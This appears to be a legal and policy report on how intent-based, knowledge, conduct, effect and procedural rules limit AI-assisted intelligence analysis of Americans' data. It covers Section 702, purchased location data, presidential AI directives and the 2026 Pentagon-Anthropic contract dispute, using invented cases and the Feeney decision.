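# Intent-based and effect-based limits on the use of AI in intelligence work

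## How intelligence agencies collect, keep and search data, and where AI comes in

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects of interest to the state, and in the process they also collect a good deal about other people. Many countries limit what their agencies may do with information about their own citizens and residents. Some of these limits are intent-based, meaning an agency breaks them only if it aims at a forbidden result, such as watching its own citizens. Others are effect-based, meaning an agency breaks them if the result occurs, whether or not anyone intended it. The distinction matters more now that agencies can use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can read and connect far more material than human analysts could.

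In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a US agency is studying a foreign businessman who buys parts for another country's missile program. The agency has lawfully collected the man's email, and the analyst asks an AI system to list and describe his contacts. The system reads four years of messages, matches addresses to names, adds phone-location records that the agency bought from a data broker, and returns sixty profiles. Fourteen of them describe Americans, including a freight agent in Houston and a graduate student who once answered a technical question. The agency now holds fourteen new files on Americans, but it is hard to see who broke a rule against intentionally surveilling Americans, because nobody set out to study these people.

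Results of this kind are by-products of permitted work. Whether intent-based rules can limit them depends first on where in the work the rules apply. Most of the evidence is American, because the US has the most complete public record of surveillance rules, court opinions and audits.

### The legal authorities

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and publishes yearly figures on their surveillance. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) reproduces the statutory definition of a "U.S. person", which covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of members who are citizens or lawful permanent residents. Both the freight agent and the freight agent's firm would therefore qualify.

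The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the main statute on surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Under its original procedure, which remains in force as Title I, an agency must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Chief Justice designates the court's eleven judges from among federal district judges. ODNI estimates that the parts of the act that require probable cause covered 606 targets in 2025, including 49 U.S. persons.

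Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, replaces the individual order with a yearly approval. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications that name categories of intelligence: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. They also submit written procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves, the agencies pick the individual targets themselves and compel US phone, email and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.

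ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. The 2025 figure is over five hundred times the number of targets under probable-cause orders. A target can be an individual or a group. ODNI also counts each phone number or email address as a separate target until an agency links it to another, so the number of distinct targets is probably somewhat lower.

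There are too many targets for the court to consider each one, so it exerts its influence through the written procedures. In February 2025 it refused the first drug-trafficking certification because the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for keeping and searching data did not explicitly state FISA's higher bar for information about a U.S. person. Such information must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to it. The government amended the text, and the court approved it in April.

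Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress did not extend it, but collection continues under a transition clause. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that any order or directive in effect at the repeal continues until its own expiry date, and that the court keeps its oversight in the meantime. The court had approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The order is classified, but a senators' letter that appears in Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) dates it to 17 March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, a date also given in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate Title I order for each target. An official told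 The Washington Times (2026) that an executive order could not provide the authority for new certifications.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress sits in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. A coalition of 27 groups objected in a letter announced on 12 November (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026), and Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, the bill was before a conference committee of the two chambers, with no decision on Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a round-up dated 4 December, reports no later developments.

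Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, covers intelligence activities that fall outside FISA, chiefly collection abroad. According to the Cato Institute (2026), it governs most of the NSA's overseas collection, and a lapse of Section 702 does not affect that collection. The order requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they handle information about U.S. persons. It does not require the FISC to approve those procedures each year, and a president can change the order without Congress.

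### From target to report

Before collecting the businessman's email under Section 702, the agency must explain in writing, with facts, why it believes that he is a non-U.S. person outside the United States and why his account is likely to yield foreign intelligence. The government's overview of the program, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, adds that three specially trained NSA analysts review each proposed target and that the Justice Department reviews a record of every decision. Rules about purpose matter most at this targeting stage. The agency must be seeking foreign intelligence, and it may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's mail, a practice known as reverse targeting. The written explanation and the reviews are procedural requirements that give overseers something to check.

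The provider then hands over the businessman's messages, including those other people sent him. Agencies call obtaining the communications of people who were not the target "incidental collection", but the term does not mean that it is accidental or rare. Anyone who collects a busy person's email for four years can foresee that some correspondents will be American, and Section 702 still permits the collection. It sets no limit on the number of Americans whose communications are collected this way. Nobody could currently tell whether the agencies had exceeded such a limit, because the government says they have been unable to devise an accurate and repeatable estimate of how often incidental collection occurs.

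FISA contains an effect-based test elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Attorney General can approve, without going to the court, some surveillance of channels that only foreign powers use, but must first certify that there is no substantial likelihood of acquiring U.S. persons' communications. That condition is workable for an embassy's private line, but it would rule out collecting the email of almost anyone who does business with Americans.

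The agency then stores the messages in raw form, before anyone has determined whether they contain foreign intelligence. From this point on, minimization procedures allow only trained staff to access the data, set a date by which the agency must delete raw data, and limit what it may keep and share about U.S. persons. These rules are again mostly procedural, and none depends on why an American's message was stored.

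Every search of the stored data must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Further rules apply when the search term belongs to a U.S. person, for example an American's name or phone number. Staff of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must then write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before they run the search. This is a conduct rule because it applies whenever someone searches with an American's identifier, whatever the motive.

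The analyst in the invented case searched for the businessman's own address, so this was an ordinary query about a foreigner, not a U.S. person query. ODNI counted 7,413 U.S. person query terms at the FBI in 2025 and 7,724 at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together, and a search of this kind would not add to either figure. It is less clear whether the extra rules would apply if the AI system then looked up each contact by name, since such look-ups resemble the searches those rules cover.

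Analysis comes next, and fewer rules apply to it. The government's overview divides the use of Section 702 into targeting, collection, query and dissemination, with no separate step for analysis. Minimization procedures govern the "use" of data in general terms. But the checks the government describes publicly, such as written reasons, prior approvals and audits, apply to choosing a target, searching the data and releasing a name. They don't cover drawing conclusions about a person from messages an analyst has already opened.

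Rules apply again when the analyst writes a report for other agencies. The report must replace a U.S. person's identity with a phrase like "a named U.S. person" unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as the identity being necessary to understand the intelligence. Recipients can ask for the name but must show a need to know it. Of the rules in this sequence, this one is closest to an effect-based limit, because it depends on what the report reveals, not on the analyst's motive. It hides the fourteen Americans' identities from readers elsewhere in government, but their profiles stay where the system produced them.

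### Where AI enters

AI can help at any stage. The NSA already uses machine learning alongside human reviewers to audit searches, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. Software could also suggest targets, but each one would still need the written explanation and approval from the three reviewers. The larger change comes after collection, when a language model can summarize messages or link names in material the agency already holds. This involves no new interception, and the agency has already satisfied the rules on targeting and collection.

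The government also points out that searches in general collect nothing new and can retrieve Americans' communications only if those were with, or in the possession of, an existing foreign target. This limit means that an AI system confined to Section 702 data could not assemble a life history of an American whom no target had ever contacted or discussed.

The limit barely restricts how closely the agency examines the Americans who are in the data. When people did the reading, most incidental messages were probably safe because analysts lacked time; an analyst with sixty contacts to check would look hard at five or six. No rule created that protection, and it disappears once software can read everything. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as arguing that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive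 picture of any person's life". *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the worry to Section 702. An agency would normally need a warrant to demand an American's messages from a provider, but it can search and analyze the same messages without one if it collected them through a foreign target. The group campaigns for a warrant requirement, but its description of the mechanism matches the government's.

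Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the Defense Department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. It is impossible to tell from the public record how often profiles like the fourteen occur. ODNI's yearly statistics cover targets, query terms and the release of names, but no series counts the summaries or profiles that software generates.

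### Bought data

The government's assurance that a search reaches only people connected to a target holds only for Section 702 data. The assurance fails once the system can also draw on purchased data, as the system did when it added phone locations to the profiles. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, a practice Amodei also singled out in his statement.

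Such data largely falls outside the rules described above because nearly all of them depend on a step that a purchase does not involve. Section 702's targeting procedures apply when an agency selects an account for collection, which it does not do when it buys bulk location records. The court reviews certifications under which the government compels companies to hand over communications, but a data broker sells willingly, so there is no order to review. The Section 702 minimization and search procedures cover information acquired under Section 702, so they do not apply to purchased data. No general federal privacy law covers these purchases either. The main remaining limits are the agencies' own procedures under Executive Order 12333, which the FISC does not approve.

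The concept of incidental collection does not fit purchased phone location data, because it assumes that an agency has a target and collects other people's data in the process. A file of phone locations has no target when the agency buys it, so a rule about whom the agency is targeting cannot apply until a person or software searches the file. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the groups opposing the renewal of Section 702 through the defense bill also want Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole.

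In early 2026, these questions came up in AI companies' contracts with the US military. Anthropic insisted on barring the use of its system for mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use AI for essentially any lawful purpose. Axios reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the purchase of Americans' records.

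## Five ways to word a prohibition

A few days after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, the two sides added a clause saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). Critics objected to the word "intentionally". The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that the government has for years described its surveillance of Americans as incidental, and therefore as unintentional. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) made a similar point about bulk purchases, where the collection of Americans' data can be "inevitable and expected" without being anyone's goal. Removing "intentionally" would have produced a different rule, as would several other changes to the wording.

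### The forms, with a sample of each

In the sample clauses below, surveilling a person means reading their private messages or compiling a record of their contacts, movements or associations. As Laperruque notes, the government has long used a narrower definition, under which only the collection of data counts and an analyst who searches for an American in stored messages is not conducting surveillance. If a contract adopts that definition, a ban on surveillance does not restrict analysis, whichever form the ban takes.

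A user breaks a purpose rule only by aiming at the forbidden result. Such a clause might read: *No user may operate the system in order to surveil a U.S. person.* Drafters must also decide how large a part the forbidden aim has to play. Section 702, in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, requires the FBI to prohibit searches "solely designed" to find evidence of a crime, so an agent with one other genuine aim does not break the rule. For collection, the same statute requires only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose", so there can be other purposes too.

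A knowledge rule forbids an act when the user knows the result will follow, whether or not the user intends it: *No user may operate the system knowing that it will surveil a U.S. person.* Section 702 combines knowledge with purpose. An agency may not intentionally acquire a message if it knows at the time that the sender and every intended recipient are in the United States. An agency that collects a purely domestic message without knowing where the parties are does not violate this provision.

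A conduct rule prohibits an act regardless of the reason for it: *No user may enter a U.S. person's name, phone number or other identifier as a search term.* Software can log every search, so an auditor can check compliance without having to determine the user's intent.

Under an effect rule, a breach depends only on what happened: *The agency breaches this agreement if its use of the system results in surveillance of a U.S. person, whatever the user intended.* The drafter can also set a tolerance, such as ten people a month, above which the agency is in breach.

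A procedural rule requires steps and leaves the outcome open: *Before running the system on data that may concern U.S. persons, the user must record a reason and obtain a lawyer's approval. The agency must delete any resulting profile of a U.S. person within thirty days unless the lawyer agrees to keep it.* Real provisions often combine forms. The FBI's rule on searches with an American's identifier is triggered by conduct and requires procedural steps. The EU's AI Act combines purpose and effect by banning certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior.

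### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, and each isolates one way in which an agency can end up surveilling Americans.

Case A is a larger version of the missile-parts example. An analyst asks an AI system to map a foreign arms broker's contacts from lawfully collected email and to write a short profile of each. Forty of the profiles describe Americans. The analyst has no special interest in Americans but expects, from experience mapping other mailboxes, that some of the contacts will be American.

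In case B, an agency buys phone-location data to study a foreign port that handles military cargo. The vendor's file contains a year of location records for every phone seen at the port, wherever its owner goes. Some owners are American sailors and contractors who later fly home. The software lists each phone's regular stops, revealing who attends a particular place of worship in Virginia.

In case C, an analyst wants to read an American lawyer's messages. Section 702 does not let the agency target the lawyer, so the analyst uses reverse targeting, naming one of the lawyer's foreign clients as the target and writing down a plausible foreign-intelligence reason.

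### What "intentionally" means

The usual American ranking of mental states comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. A person acts purposely when causing a result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is "practically certain". A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have. Proof of a more culpable state also satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a rule that requires knowledge also covers a person who acts purposely.

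In case A, an analyst who wanted the Americans' profiles would have acted purposely, and one who felt sure the map would include Americans would have acted knowingly. One who thought this was a serious possibility and went ahead without good reason would perhaps have been reckless, and one who never considered it would perhaps have been negligent. A drafter could also write a recklessness or negligence rule, which would cover more than a knowledge rule but less than an effect rule, because a careful person can still cause a bad result.

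In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. Pennsylvania has enacted the same test in the General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, which defines "intentionally" by the actor's "conscious object". Under this reading, OpenAI's clause is a purpose rule.

Even then there is room for argument, because the Code treats circumstances differently from results. To act purposely, a person must aim at a result but need only be aware of a circumstance. If nationality is a circumstance, the analyst in case A who deliberately profiles a contact, knowing that the contact is American, has purposely profiled an American, even though nationality played no part in the choice. If the clause instead forbids a result, the surveillance of Americans, the analyst has not breached it, because the analyst did not aim at that result. OpenAI's published clause could be read either way, and an agency's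 lawyers would presumably prefer the reading that permits the work.

The Code also limits the use of deliberate ignorance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. An agency in case B could not escape such a knowledge rule by choosing not to check whether the file contained Americans' phones.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney*, a 1979 decision on sex discrimination, shows how much foreseen harm a purpose test can permit. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs, ranking any veteran who passed the exam ahead of every nonveteran, whatever their scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran who had lost out on jobs, relied on an old legal presumption that people intend the natural and foreseeable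 consequences of their actions. A lower-court judge had written that the preference inevitably excluded women.

The Court agreed that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men, and said it would be disingenuous to call the harm to women unforeseeable. It still ruled for the state, seven to two. The majority held that a discriminatory purpose means lawmakers chose a course at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" that effect.

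An agency that runs a program in spite of what it reveals about Americans would pass the same test. The number of Americans affected would not be decisive either, because the majority thought that intent is not "amenable to calibration" and either influenced the decision or did not. The scale and certainty of a result can still serve as evidence. When harm is as inevitable as it was in Massachusetts, a judge may draw a strong inference that somebody wanted it. But the majority called this inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". It found that the inference failed where a legitimate policy explained the result, and intelligence agencies can nearly always point to such a policy.

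Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its choice. He also asked how else the state could have helped veterans, and noted that other states gave them extra points instead of absolute priority. A reviewer could ask the same question in case A. If the software could have masked the American contacts and the map would have been just as useful, the agency's claim that it merely tolerated the profiles becomes harder to believe.

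Congress and companies negotiating contracts may still write effect rules after *Feeney*. The Court was interpreting the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and it described weighing a law's effects as a job for legislatures. The decision also does not fix the meaning of "intentionally" in a contract. A court reading a contract might give more weight to the presumption that Feeney relied on, which would bring "intentionally" close to "knowingly".

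### Side effects and means

Moral philosophers have argued over the same distinction for much longer, usually under the name of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's defense of killing in self-defense. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The standard example compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One kills them to break the enemy's morale, while the other aims at a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Many people think only the first pilot acts wrongly.

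Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation of the doctrine has four conditions: the act itself must be good or at least morally neutral, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm. Michael Walzer added that the agent must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the harm small. A clause that bans only intentional surveillance includes only the condition about intention. An agency could comply with it in case A while keeping all forty profiles for no good reason, which the full doctrine would not permit.

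Another difficulty is that some harms are so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the agent intended or merely foresaw them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Case A, the analyst came to understand the broker by profiling the Americans, because a map of contacts consists of information about the contacts. Yet the analyst can say that the aim was to understand the broker and that the Americans' profiles were a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

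Warren Quinn's proposal at least separates case A from case B. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The agency involves the forty Americans in case A in that way, since each profile fills in part of the map, but not the worshippers in case B, since it learns nothing about the port from their attendance. On Quinn's view, case A needs a stronger justification. Legal drafters rarely make this distinction, and an ordinary purpose rule would probably treat both cases as by-products.

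Whether people judge a result to be intended may also depend on whether they approve of it. In experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. Most people would say that a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people foresees the death of the one person on the other track but does not intend it. They may say the death was intended if the bystander diverted the trolley to save a rare flower. For the same reason, an official who believes in a surveillance program may be quick to class its results as side effects.

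### Which form covers which case

The table applies the five sample clauses to the three cases, using the wide definition of surveillance given above.

| Form of rule | A: contact map | B: port data | C: pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably not, unless a reviewer treats the profiles as the chosen means | No | Yes, if someone can prove the pretext |
| Knowledge | Yes, if the analyst was practically certain that the map would profile Americans | Yes, if the user knew that the software would trace Americans' movements | Yes |
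| Conduct: no searches by an American's identifier | No, unless the software looks up contacts by name | No | No, if the analyst searches only for the client |
| Effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not if the rule tolerates ten people a month |
| Procedural | Only if someone skips a step | Only if someone skips a step | Only if a false reason counts as a breach |

The sample conduct rule works poorly because it prohibits a single act that none of the three analysts needs to perform. A rule against running profiling software on bulk location data would cover case B, but a drafter would have to think of that act in advance. The effect rule covers the most, but its reach depends on the tolerance it sets. A limit of ten people a month would stop the contact map but allow the analyst in case C to read one lawyer's mail, which is the worst abuse of the three. The procedural rule forbids none of the results,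 but it forces the analyst in case C to put a lie in writing, which an investigator could later compare with what the analyst actually read.

### The argument against relying on purpose

The doubts about purpose rules can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A purpose rule forbids only acts that have the forbidden aim.
2. Intelligence work regularly produces the forbidden result without that aim.
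3. The rules that apply later, to keeping, searching and sharing data, do not reliably catch the result.
4. People outside an agency can seldom verify its purpose.

A purpose rule alone does not bound the outcome, meaning it does not guarantee that the outcome stays below some level even if everyone complies. The analyst in case A could profile four thousand Americans instead of forty with the same aim.

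The premise about aims is close to a definition, although it depends on reading "intentionally" narrowly. The claim that by-products occur regularly is a factual one, with good public evidence. Laperruque cites the US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred were American, the military would have received the movements of nearly a million Americans. That share is hypothetical, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has described a similar mixture in its own data. The DIA told Senator Wyden that the phone-location data it receives is "global in scope" and that the vendor does not label it as American or foreign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*.

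These two premises show that a purpose rule alone does not limit the outcome. The argument also needs the premise about later rules, because no agency works under a purpose rule alone. If deletion deadlines and search rules reliably caught the forty profiles, it would matter much less that the analyst never aimed at them. The premise about later rules is the most contestable of the four claims, and only the record of how those rules work in practice can settle it.

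Purpose is hard to verify even in case C, the one case that a purpose rule clearly covers. Marshall wrote in *Feeney* that "reliable evidence of subjective intentions is seldom obtainable", and the majority also accepted that proof must usually rest on objective facts. The statute in *Feeney* and its history were public, but an analyst's reasons for choosing a target are usually classified, and the analyst writes the record that reviewers read. Verification is harder still when an AI system picks its own search terms, since the system may have no intentions to verify.

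### In defense of purpose rules

Defenders of purpose rules can fairly reply that an effect rule misses the difference between legitimate work and abuse. Suppose the agencies in cases A and C read the same message between the same American and the same foreigner. An effect rule counts one breach in each case, even though the purpose makes the first ordinary intelligence work and the second an abuse of power. A strict effect rule could also help the wrong people, since a foreign arms broker could gain some protection from surveillance by writing to more Americans. An advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence raised a related concern about purchased data in a 2022 report. The Washington Times (2023) quotes the panel as saying that the intelligence community "cannot willingly blind itself to this information", although the panel also warned that unfettered access increases the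 agencies' power in ways that may exceed constitutional traditions.

However, a rule can treat purpose as a sign of abuse without making it part of the definition of a violation. Section 702 requires the FBI to adopt zero tolerance for willful misconduct in searches for Americans and escalating consequences for unintentional violations. Both are violations, but the state of mind affects the penalty. The *Model Penal Code* similarly classes offenses that require no guilty state of mind as violations, which generally rank below crimes. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, defend a similar division in ethics. They hold that an agent's intentions help us judge how the agent reasoned, but do not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

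The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that agencies cannot always foresee or avoid a result. Like FISA's test for channels that only foreign powers use, an effect rule with no tolerance would rule out most email collection. Agencies have more control once the data has arrived. The DIA told Wyden that it identifies the points inside the United States when location data arrives and moves them to a separate database. An agency in case B that did the same could study the port without running its software on the trips to the place of worship.

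## The wording of AI restrictions in presidential directives and company contracts

Two presidents have issued rules on AI in national security work since October 2024, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and a supplier fought over the AI rules in their contracts. Few of these texts follow any one of the five forms exactly. Most refer to existing law, and several also depend on the user's aim, so it takes some work to find out what they forbid.

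### The 2024 Framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under President Biden, applied whenever an agency used AI as part of a national security system, such as a computer system for intelligence work. It barred any use of AI that would break domestic or international law. That ban applied regardless of the user's intent, but it covered only uses that were already illegal. The framework also listed nine more specific prohibited uses. The list's opening phrase, which applies to every item, bars agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do what follows.

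The item closest to domestic surveillance forbids an agency to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legal rights such as free expression and association. An agency breaches it only if it intends to track them and has no other ground for doing so. Tracking people just because they attended a protest would be a breach. But if one protester had also phoned a foreign embassy, the agency could cite the call as a second ground for tracking that person. In case B, where location data bought to study a foreign port reveals who attends a place of worship in Virginia, the agency clearly would not breach the restriction, because it followed those phones for having been at the port and learned about the worship afterwards.

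Two other items contain the word "unlawfully". Agencies may not use AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage someone because of race, religion or several other traits. These items prohibit only what some other law already prohibits, and the introductory phrase about intent can make them narrower than that law. For example, some American discrimination statutes cover practices with an unjustified unequal effect, whatever the employer intended. The Framework's item would not cover unintended effects of this kind, which would fall under the general ban on illegal uses.

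Some restrictions are worded as purpose rules but work more like conduct rules. For example, agencies may not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. The reference to purpose made little difference with older software, because an agency had to build or buy a tool for the job. A general-purpose model, however, might guess at ethnicity unprompted when an analyst asks it to describe the people in a set of photographs. The guess would then be in the file, but the analyst would not have broken the rule because the request was not made for that purpose.

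Two more items are in effect procedural requirements. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the work. It could circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they carried sufficient warnings. The word "solely" matters here too, because an analyst who rewrites a few paragraphs can argue that the report no longer needs a warning.

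The Framework applied a different test to its second category, "high-impact" AI. A use fell into this category, regardless of intent, if the system's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to civil liberties or privacy, among other things. The Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect their liberty, their job or their right to enter the country.

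This effect test is unusual because it depends on what the output influences, not what it reveals. In case A, an analyst who maps an arms broker's contacts ends up with forty profiles of Americans. If officials later relied on one of the profiles to put its subject on a watchlist, the system would probably count as high-impact. If the analyst just read all forty and filed them, the agency could plausibly conclude that the use was not high-impact, because no decision followed.

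An agency could still go ahead with a use that carried the label, but it had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, keep a human accountable and monitor the results. Under a stricter provision, agencies were not supposed to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its unmitigated risks, but each agency made that judgment itself. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time if following them would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to put the reasons in writing and report each waiver to the department's head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The public would have learned only how many waivers each department had granted and how many were still active.

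### NSPM-11

The Framework ceased to apply on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's AI memorandum and its "associated guidance". President Trump's replacement has no list of prohibited uses comparable to the one from 2024. It limits surveillance in one sentence of section 2(d), which bars agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the memorandum paid lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law.

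The accusation is fair for the word "unlawful", since a ban on unlawful conduct covers only what the law already forbids. "Unauthorized" could add a little, because an analyst can break an agency's internal rules without breaking a statute, for example by skipping an approval that only agency policy requires. But an agency that writes its own authorization rules can also relax them. The other two items in the sentence have no such qualifier. Section 2(d) bans using AI to censor free speech, whether or not the censorship is lawful.

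The next sentence of NSPM-11 is broader, requiring every use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution, and the laws and regulations that protect American citizens' privacy. Unlike the 2024 list, it does not mention intent or purpose. A defender of the memorandum could argue that this makes it stricter, because a use that violates a privacy law also breaches the memorandum even if nobody intended the violation.

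The problem with the memorandum's restrictions is that they take most of their content from existing law. Where that law depends on purpose, as the Section 702 targeting rules do, the restrictions do too. The analyst in case A has followed Section 702, so the surveillance is lawful. In case B, no general federal privacy law restricts the purchase. Only case C is clearly unlawful, because the analyst names a foreign client as the target as a pretext for reading an American lawyer's mail, and that was already unlawful before June. The memorandum does not define "civil liberties", which might mean something wider than current law.

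The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for these obligations but creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. Its only concrete penalty is that agencies must, as far as the law allows, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the ability to disable a system the military depends on or prevent its use. As in 2024, waivers of up to a year are available, but they exempt a supplier from termination rather than an agency from a safeguard.

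More detailed limits may follow. NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the policy does not appear to be public. The memorandum calls for "implementation and reporting requirements" and for consistency, where appropriate, with the rules for other government systems, which suggests that the policy will be procedural. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the limits may stay secret. For now, there seems to be no public, government-wide equivalent of the 2024 list or the safeguards for high-impact uses.

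### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

A contract can be stricter than the law, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether theirs should be. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought.

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept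 those two bans.

Anthropic kept its ban on surveillance partly because it believed, according to the California court, that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that using Claude for them could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A rule that bans only certain purposes cannot prevent such unintended collection, because the user has no forbidden purpose. The bulk purchases of Americans' records that Amodei had criticized are generally lawful, so a clause permitting all lawful uses would allow an agency to run those records through Claude.

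Anthropic's ban, as the court describes it, does not refer to intent. Its weakness is that it covers only "mass" surveillance. The forty profiles in case A hardly qualify, and reading one lawyer's mail in case C certainly does not. Case B is a better candidate because the software follows every phone in the file.

It is also unclear whether scale is measured per analyst or across the department. If ten thousand analysts each map one mailbox, and each map profiles forty Americans, the department has 400,000 profiles although no single analyst has acted on a mass scale. The full contracts are not public, and a definition elsewhere in them could resolve this.

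The Pentagon appears to have objected less to the surveillance ban itself than to a supplier imposing it. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that the department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it.

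Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". By his account, the company's leaders also said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. A commander might reasonably object to that. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage restrictions.

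Parnell's and Michael's statements are hard to reconcile on surveillance. If the law already forbids everything the clause forbids, the clause places no further limit on the Pentagon. Otherwise, the clause bans some legal activities, most obviously the analysis of purchased data. Michael may have been thinking mainly of the weapons restriction. The department may also have been willing to accept the limit but not to let a company decide what it meant.

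By then, Hegseth had made the demand general in a memorandum of 9 January, which required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That wording should therefore also be the starting point for other suppliers, such as Google and xAI. Such a clause belongs to none of the five forms, because it adds no limit of its own and leaves users with whatever rules about purpose, conduct and procedure the law contains.

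### The lawsuits

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the courts have ruled in opposite ways.

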